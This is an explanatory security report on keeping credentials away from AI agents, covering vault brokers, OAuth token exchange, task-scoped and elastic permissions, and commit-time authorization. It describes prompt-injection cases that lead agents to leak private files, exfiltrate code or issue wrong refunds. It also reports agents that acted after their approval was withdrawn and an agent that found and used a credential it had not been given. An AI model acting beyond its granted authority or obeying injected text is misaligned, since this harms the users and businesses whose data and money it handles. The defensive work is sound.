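OpenAI's vaults work much like Anthropic's, with a placeholder in the sandbox and a proxy outside it. They accept only exact host names, not patterns, and supply the key only over encrypted connections.

Anthropic's running sessions pick up a new key without a restart, while an OpenAI sandbox keeps the old one until the team starts a new session. Deleting a key from OpenAI's vault doesn't stop a running session or revoke the key at the service that issued it, so the team has to do both after a leak.

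Neither company's placeholder works when a program has to calculate something from the key. Amazon's cloud services, for example, require the program to compute a signature from the key, and a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. OpenAI advises keeping such a key in the builder's own application and giving the agent a tool for the operation, which is how the shop's refund tool works.

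### Weaker measures and the copies they prevent

Many teams start with simpler measures, such as moving keys out of files, hiding variables from the agent's commands, or masking secrets in its output. Each removes some copies of the key, but the agent may still get the original.

| Measure | Key in a file | Key in the environment | Key in the model's context | Key in logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets manager the agent can query | Prevented | Not prevented if the team loads the key there | Not prevented | Not prevented |
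| Hiding variables from commands | Not prevented | Prevented for commands, but not for the agent program | Prevented only if the key would have come from a variable | Same as for the context |
| Masking output | Not prevented | Not prevented | Exact copies prevented, if masking comes first | Exact copies prevented |
| Broker outside the sandbox | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented unless the service returns the key | Same as for the context |

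The last row applies only if the team has removed every other copy of the key from the sandbox, because a broker doesn't stop the agent from reading a copy left in an old `.env` file.

#### Secrets managers

A secrets manager encrypts keys, controls who can fetch them and makes them easier to replace, which is much better than keeping them in a text file on a laptop. But an agent with permission to fetch the payment key still receives the same string that used to be in the file, and the output of the fetch command may enter the model's context. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* likewise notes that agent-written code can read a stored secret once somebody loads it into an environment variable.

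*SUDP* (2026), a proposal for controlling how agents use secrets, points out that secrets managers rely on somebody having already decided whether to allow a request. The manager can confirm that the agent may fetch the payment key, but it can't check whether the agent will use the key for a refund or post it on a website.

The same manager is much safer behind a broker. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a broker that can fetch a key from 1Password or AWS Secrets Manager when a request needs it. The lookup happens on the developer's machine, outside the sandbox, and the agent has only a placeholder. If the lookup fails, the manager's error output may contain sensitive information, so Docker hides it by default.

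#### Hidden variables

Filtering environment variables, as Codex can do on a developer's machine, leaves keys stored in files readable and breaks any command that needs a hidden key. With a broker, a test that calls the payment service still works because the variable is still set, though to a fake value.

#### Masking

Masking secrets in command output, as Dotenvx does, helps only if it happens before the model reads the output. If a company masks its logs afterward, the logs won't show the key, but it will already be in the conversation.

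*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* attributes 73.5% of the issues it found to debug logging. Agent software feeds log messages to the model, so any secret printed in them reaches the model too.

Such leaks may still be rare. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) searched the code of about 48,700 skills and flagged 2,511 that might print a credential. Of these, 433 had something resembling a credential near the print command, but only 22 printed a real secret. The others printed things like a host name, a file path or a masked preview. A second search method produced 652 more candidates, and about 11% of a sample of 100 were real leaks. Together, these results suggest around 90 leaking skills, or 0.2% of the total.

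The earlier study found a higher rate, with 352 confirmed leaks among 17,022 skills, or about 2%. Its researchers used a different collection of skills and ran them, which also reveals secrets that appear only at run time. Neither study shows how often people use the leaking skills.

A broker makes most of these mistakes harmless, because a skill that prints its key prints a placeholder.

### The vault experiment

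On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested whether code in a sandbox could use a credential without being able to read it. They ran two experiments with Corvic Security Vault, their own company's product, one connecting to GitHub and the other to FRED, a source of economic data. Before the tests, they wrote down the result they expected from each of 16 probes. All 16 had the expected security outcome.

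The most important probe was a request for the account details of a GitHub user. It succeeded, although the code that sent it contained no token. The other probes looked for the token or tried to get it sent elsewhere:

- **In the sandbox:** none of the 20 environment variables contained a recognisable secret, and none of 12 common locations for credential files existed.
- **At other services:** three websites that repeat whatever they receive showed no token. OpenAI's API rejected a request for lacking a login, so the vault hadn't sent the GitHub token there.
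- **From the cloud platform:** requests to the internal addresses where Google's and Amazon's machines obtain credentials timed out. Unit 42's researchers had used such an address to get their token from Vertex AI.

The successful request matters because the other results would look the same if the vault had never supplied a token. The experiment with FRED had no such success. FRED expects the key in the web address, but the vault was configured to send it in a header, so FRED returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues scored this failure separately from the 16 security probes. Nothing leaked, but because the connection failed, the probes in that experiment are weaker evidence that the vault can protect a key while using it.

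Kenney and colleagues call the study small and say it isn't a certification. Sixteen probes can't show how often the vault would fail. They didn't test redirects, a compromised destination, or how the vault encrypts its keys. They also used a fixed set of probes rather than an agent under attack, and they suggest a standard prompt injection test as the most valuable next step.

#### What the ratings leave over

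Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats before and after a company introduces such a vault. They multiplied a score for likelihood by one for impact, each from 1 to 5, so the maximum is 25. The scores are expert judgments, not measurements.

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Over-privileged connection | 20 | 15 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
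| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connection | 9 | 6 |
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Key sent to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
| Key found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |

The largest drops are for threats that require someone to obtain the key. The drop for pasted secrets, from 25 to 4, also depends on people's habits, because a vault can't stop an employee from typing a key into a chat. Kenney and colleagues recommend software that detects and blocks this.

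An over-privileged connection remains the biggest threat because a vault doesn't change what a token permits. This rating is more credible because the researchers had a commercial reason to report a larger improvement.

The score for indirect prompt injection falls by more than half. That reduction may be too large, since an attacker can still get the agent to use the key.

In Noma's demonstration on GitHub, the agent read a private file and posted its contents in a public comment. Both requests went to GitHub, so a broker that checked only the host would have added the token to each. To stop the leak, the broker would have needed a rule blocking requests for the private repository.

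## Giving the agent its own, narrower permissions

A broker leaves a token's permissions unchanged. To narrow them, builders can replace the borrowed key in four main ways, listed here from least to most work:

| Replacement | What the service must support | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated account with a restricted key | Accounts for programs, and separate permissions for separate actions | The key works for anyone who copies it, and every user gets the same access |
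| Workload identity | Tokens from an issuer that the company runs or trusts | The identity's role may be far too broad |
| Delegated access for each user | OAuth, and a check of the user's own permissions | The agent can use access that the current task doesn't need |
| Permissions for one task | Checks on details such as the order number and the amount | Somebody has to work out what the task needs |

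### A dedicated account with a restricted key

The online shop's team could create an account called `refund-agent` at the payment service, let it refund single orders, and put its key on the hosting platform in place of the engineer's. The team could then revoke the agent's key without breaking the engineer's scripts, and her name would no longer appear beside each refund in the log.

To find the right permissions, the team could run the agent against the payment service's test system and add a permission whenever a legitimate request returns a 403 error. The team will find only the permissions needed for the cases it thinks to test. If refunds on orders paid in instalments need another permission, the team may not find out until a customer reports a failed refund.

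A separate account helps less if the service doesn't offer narrow permissions, as with Prisma Postgres. Where narrower permissions exist, they often limit the type of action but not its details, so an agent allowed to issue refunds may be able to refund any order for any amount.

The new key is also still static, but some services offer short-lived tokens instead. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, a GitHub App (an identity on GitHub that belongs to a program) can obtain tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. But the program needs a private key to request those tokens, so the team still has one long-lived secret to protect.

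### A workload identity

With a workload identity, the agent doesn't need a stored secret, because the platform that runs it vouches for it.

1. The platform starts the agent and gives it a signed document that states its identity and soon expires.
2. The agent sends this document to the company's authorization server, the component that issues tokens.
3. The server verifies the signature, looks up what this identity may do and returns a short-lived access token.
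4. The agent uses the token and requests another when it expires.

The identity needs a name that different systems can recognise. A February working draft from the IETF (2026), the body that develops internet standards, describes a widely used format called SPIFFE. A SPIFFE name has a trust domain, such as a company's, and a path. The shop's agent might be named `spiffe://shop.example/refund-agent`.

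The connected service has to accept tokens from the company's authorization server, but an outside payment company may accept only API keys. In that case, the shop could build an internal refund service that holds the payment key and accepts the agent's tokens.

Builders don't have to paste in a key, so they can't leave one in a `.env` file. But the permissions may be no narrower than before. The Vertex AI agents that Unit 42 tested had temporary tokens, but their default identity could still read every storage bucket in the project.

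### Delegated access for each user

A workload identity identifies the agent but not the person who asked for the refund. User credentials identify the person, but if the agent sends the user's own token, the service may not be able to tell the agent from the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends delegation instead, where the token identifies both the user and the agent.

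A program can get such a token through OAuth token exchange, an internet standard (RFC 8693). *AI Identity* (2026) explains that the agent presents its own credential and the user's token to the authorization server, which issues a new token.

#### One refund through token exchange

Carol, a support worker at the shop, asks the agent at 10:00 to refund order 48213. She logged in to the support tool at 9:00, and the tool passes her token to the agent. The agent sends the authorization server this request, shown here with dummy tokens and without the usual encoding:

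```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.shop.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=CAROLS-TOKEN
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=AGENTS-TOKEN
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&audience=https://refunds.shop.example
&scope=refunds.create
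```

The subject token represents Carol, and the actor token represents the agent, which could have obtained it through its workload identity. The last two lines specify where the agent wants to use the new token and what for. The server checks both tokens, confirms that this agent may act for Carol, and issues a token with much less access:

| | Carol's token | The new token |
|---|---|---|
| User (`sub`) | `carol` | `carol` |
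| Acting agent (`act`) | None | `refund-agent` |
| Audience (`aud`) | `https://support.shop.example` | `https://refunds.shop.example` |
| Scope (`scope`) | `orders.read customers.edit refunds.create` | `refunds.create` |
| Valid | 9:00 to 17:00 | 10:00 to 10:10 |

The refund service verifies the token's signature, audience, expiry and scope. It should also check whether Carol herself may issue refunds, because a scope limits what an application may do for a user but *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that it doesn't define the user's own access. The service can then record both names:

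```
10:03  user=carol  actor=refund-agent  action=refund  order=48213  result=allowed
```

If an injected instruction led the agent to send this token to the customer database, the database should reject it because it was issued for a different audience.

The standard doesn't guarantee that the new token is narrower. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that a program may request and receive more scopes than an earlier program in the chain had. The shop therefore has to configure its server to refuse any scope that Carol's token lacks.

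Narrower permissions matter more when one agent passes work to another. RFC 8693 lets a token list several acting parties, nested one inside another, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that recording the chain doesn't reduce the permissions at each step. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes research systems that address this with tokens designed to lose permissions as agents pass them on.

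#### Ten minutes compared with a year

A one-year key is valid for 52,560 times as long as the new ten-minute token. If someone finds an old log containing both, the token has almost certainly expired, but the key may still work.

The ratio overstates the benefit if an attacker takes over the agent itself. The agent has Carol's token, so the attacker can repeat the exchange until 17:00. That gives the attacker up to eight hours, about a thousandth of a year. The shop could shorten this by also giving Carol's token a shorter life, but she might have to log in more often.

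A short token lifetime also doesn't prevent a bad refund at 10:03. The agent needs about a second to send the request, and the token is valid because Carol has just asked for a legitimate refund. The token's scope doesn't limit the agent to order 48213, so a planted instruction could lead it to refund a different order, or hundreds, before 10:10.

#### The user's access is usually broader than the task

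Carol's job covers every customer, but her request concerned only one. Alice's access can also be broader than her request needs. She is allowed to read the salary files, so if she asks her assistant about holidays and it uses her access, it can open those files even though the question doesn't require them. User credentials keep Bob from seeing Alice's data, but they don't protect Alice from an agent that misuses her access while working for her.

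Two permissions can also be harmless separately but dangerous together. In an example from *Bounded Agents*, a token lets an agent read documents and send email. Nothing in the token prevents the agent from emailing a confidential document to an outsider. The paper proposes tracking what the agent has already done and refusing forbidden combinations.

### Permissions for one task

OAuth has an extension for more precise requests, called Rich Authorization Requests. It lets a token carry structured details as well as a scope. Carol's could include:

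```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "refund",
    "order": "48213",
    "max_amount": "35.00",
    "currency": "USD"
  }
]
```

The refund service has to compare every request with these details. It would then reject a refund for another order, but not an undeserved refund for order 48213. It also needs to mark the permission as used, or the agent could refund the same order twice.

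Carol selected the order from a list, so the program has the details without using the model. If she had written "sort out the complaints in my queue", someone or something would have to translate that into specific orders and amounts.

#### Can software work out what a task needs?

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for broad roles because nobody could change a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can calculate the permissions it requires when assigning the work. The paper adds that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however capable it is. That protection fails if the agent finds a credential elsewhere, as the PocketOS agent did.

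In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) propose having a model draft a short-lived permission from the user's request, the workflow's instructions, the tool descriptions and the environment. Each source may fill in only certain fields of the permission, so text in a tool description can't set a field that only the user should decide. Ordinary code then checks the permission before the agent changes anything.

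In *Beyond OAuth* (2026), each service interprets the user's task itself. Suppose a user asks for a transfer from Chase to Citi equal to a quarter of their Citi balance. A model at Chase turns the task into code, and Chase accepts only calls that match the code. The user must review every task carefully. The design also reduces privacy, since Chase can calculate the Citi balance from the transfer. *Beyond OAuth* treats this loss of privacy as acceptable because the user chose to link the accounts.

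Both approaches depend on a clear request. *Beyond OAuth* suggests that the agent restate an ambiguous task and wait for the user to confirm it. The rest of the paper assumes that the task is unambiguous, so it doesn't show how often users would have to confirm a task or how many mistakes they would miss.

Models don't reliably judge which permissions a task needs. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites AuthBench, a test in which coding agents often left out necessary permissions and misjudged unnecessary ones. The paper also cites a test in which models gave their subagents too much access to shared workspaces.

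#### What task limits achieve when they are correct

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested narrow permissions on tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs for testing prompt injection. The researchers wrote the correct limits themselves instead of asking a model to choose them. They ran a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with broad and with narrow permissions, and added an attack to some of the text it read.

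Attacks succeeded more often with broad permissions than with narrower ones. The difference was 58.3 percentage points when both versions shared the same model output until their permissions made a difference, and 33.3 points when they ran separately. The direction is plausible, but the design implies only six tasks and 12 runs per condition, so the 58.3-point difference amounts to seven runs. Its interval extends from 25 to 91.7 points.

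The experiment provides less evidence about how much narrower permissions interfere with legitimate work. The model never completed the refund task or reached the instruction planted in it, and it failed the rent task every time, whatever its permissions.

*SkillScope* tested a related method on agent skills. Its software tries a skill on different tasks, identifies actions that a task doesn't permit or need, and rewrites the skill so that those actions run only when a task needs them. One skill was supposed to chart a user's work sessions but also sent the report and the computer's command history to an outside recipient.

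The researchers found excess actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or 9.6%. Rewriting the skills reduced how often these actions ran by 88.56%, and every legitimate task they tested still worked. But rewriting a skill doesn't change the agent's credential, so any excess action that still runs has whatever access the credential gives.

### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes letting an agent's permissions grow and shrink as it works. The agent starts with a small baseline set and can temporarily gain more, within limits its owner sets. Each addition uses up part of a budget that refills over time, and the agent sees how much it would use before choosing an action.

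In the paper's example, the costs work like this:

- **Power:** read access has a weight of 1, write access 3 and administration 9.
- **Risk:** the weight is multiplied as the agent approaches the dangerous combination of untrusted text, private data and a way to change something or send data out. The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three and 3 with two. No budget can buy all three.
- **Repetition:** frequent requests raise the price of the next one.
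- **Time:** read access expires after at most 60 minutes and write access after 20.

Suppose the agent has read public issues, which count as untrusted text, and now has to fix a failing build in a public repository. Read access to the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Read and write access together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, because write access adds a second risk.

An economical agent reads for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, adds write access for six more and then gives up both. Adding write access raises the price to 14 units a minute, so the total is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would cost 240 units.

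In a second example, an injected instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to eight private repositories, but the system refuses it permission to publish. The ninth repository exceeds the budget, so the system sends the owner one request for 22 private repositories during a job that was supposed to summarise issues.

Both examples come from a small simulation with settings chosen for illustration, and the paper reports no tests with real agents. Nobody yet knows whether models would respond to the costs. The agent in the second example also read code from eight private repositories. The limits prevent publication only if every route for publishing goes through the system, and a token left in a file would let the agent bypass it.

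The design would also refuse some legitimate work. An agent that has read untrusted text and private code can't write to a public repository, even if the owner wants it to move some of the code there. The owner would have to grant an exception or use another process to prepare the code. An attacker could also use up the budget and leave the agent unable to do its job.

### Checking authority when the action takes effect

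Carol might approve a refund at 10:03 and cancel it at 10:04 because the parcel has turned up. If the agent had already prepared the request and nobody checked again, the refund would go out at 10:05. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service checks permission at the moment it makes the change. For Carol's refund, it would check that:

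- her approval is still in force;
- the facts behind it still hold, such as the parcel being missing;
- any required steps, such as a fraud check, are complete;
- the order and amount match what she approved;
- nobody has cancelled the task.

The service must do this as part of the refund, so that nothing can change between the check and the payment. All the evidence must also belong to the same approval. Otherwise, the software could combine an old approval still in force with up-to-date facts from a newer approval that Carol has withdrawn.

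Santos-Grueiro found 17 patched security flaws of this general kind in three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments the user hadn't seen. In the other five, something changed after the approval, for example when someone rewrote an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 were in OpenClaw, so the count doesn't show how common such flaws are across agents.

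#### Do agents notice that they have lost permission?

Santos-Grueiro also gave five models 18 simulated business tasks. The instructions said that the agent could make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent began, the approval or one of the conditions changed. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for checking the status. The table shows how often each model completed the task without valid permission when the service didn't check:

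| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's safety filters blocked many of its runs.

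The first column is partly a result of the design. In 22 of the 36 cases, an agent without a signal could not have discovered the change. But each model went ahead in more than half of the cases where its ordinary tools could have shown that something had changed. With a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models almost always held back. Qwen sent the change before a notice could arrive in 12 of its 15 cases, but Gemma went ahead in at least eight cases after receiving one.

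When the service did check, no unauthorized change went through. That follows from the design, because the service checked changes against the same rule the researcher used to score them.

#### The costs of checking

- **Refused actions:** in this study, the service refused none of the changes in runs where the permission stayed valid. In another test, an approval covered one version of an entire support ticket, so a change to an unrelated field led to three or four refusals per model.
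- **Unfinished work:** after losing permission, an agent could regain it legitimately in 42 of each model's 108 runs with a protected service. The models succeeded in between 9 and 30 of those.
- **Delay:** the proposed software added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50. The comparison was with a service that performed the same checks directly, so it doesn't give the full cost of adding checks to a service that has none.
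- **Competing changes:** when 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded. Its change made the others' approvals out of date.

The study used scripted approvers, so it doesn't measure the burden on people. Every outdated approval may require someone to approve again.

The check is also only as strict as the approval. If the shop has a standing rule that allows any refund below $50, an attacker's request for a $35 refund passes the check. When a separate service handles approvals, the proposed design issues a single-use permission that expires, but that permission can remain valid for a short time after Carol withdraws her approval.

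### When to ask a person

Some actions can't be undone, such as emailing a confidential file to a stranger. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* recommends forbidding these actions or requiring approval every time, because a leak can happen in seconds and a spending limit would take effect too late.

The approval request should describe the action, not just ask whether to continue. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of an email approval that names the recipients and attachment. For a refund, Carol might see "Refund $35.00 on order 48213 to the original card". The program should take those details from the refund request it is about to send, because an injected instruction can change a description the agent writes.

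Asking a person to approve every action soon takes a lot of time. If the shop issues 400 refunds a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, approvals take three hours and 20 minutes a day. If only the 5% of refunds above $100 need approval, they take ten minutes. An attacker could then request many small refunds, so the shop also needs a limit per customer or per day.

People may also start approving requests without reading them. The elastic proposal would combine related requests, so the owner in its example makes one decision instead of 22. The paper lists as an open question whether this helps people catch malicious requests.

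Some actions don't need approval if the service can make them reversible. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions gives a customer time to notice a mistake, so nobody has to approve each deletion in advance.

### Which standards are ready

Carol's ten-minute token relies on published standards. Much of what agents need beyond it is still in draft or planned:

| Document or feature | Status in late 2026 |
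|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0, token exchange and Rich Authorization Requests | Published internet standards |
| OAuth 2.1, a consolidated version of OAuth | Draft |
| MCP authorization, version of 28 July 2026 | Current specification, but optional |
| Agent identity and delegation in MCP | Planned |
| IETF guidance on agent identity | Working group draft |

#### The Model Context Protocol

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) binds each token to one MCP server. A client must name the server when it requests a token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other server. This prevents one server from using a token at another, but a server may still use its builder's static key to access the service behind it.

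For MCP servers on the user's own machine, the specification recommends reading credentials from the environment instead of using this process. Borrowed keys can therefore stay in the environment, where they are most commonly stored.

The specification also tells clients to request only the scopes they need. The server should list the needed scopes, but if it doesn't, the client requests every scope the server advertises. When an agent needs more access later, the client requests the new scopes together with the ones it requested before. An agent that started with `files:read` and needed `files:write` once therefore keeps both for later tasks until the token expires or someone revokes it. This avoids repeated logins, but the elastic proposal does the opposite and removes unused access.

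In an August roadmap, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledge that its authorization is built for a person who approves access in a browser. They plan to support agents that have their own identities, act for absent users or pass narrower access to other agents. They plan to rely on workload identity and token exchange, and want these to replace pasted API keys and long-lived tokens.

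#### The IETF, NIST and OWASP

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply existing standards to agents and doesn't define a new protocol. Its authors work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. An IETF working group has since adopted the document, and a new draft, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`, has replaced the original version. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, not that the IETF has approved it as a standard.

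In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper for a project on the identity and authorization of software and AI agents. The paper sets no requirements, because NIST was still asking for comments on what the project should cover. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, included identity and privilege abuse in its December 2025 list of the ten main risks for agentic applications. Companies can follow that guidance without waiting for the drafts.
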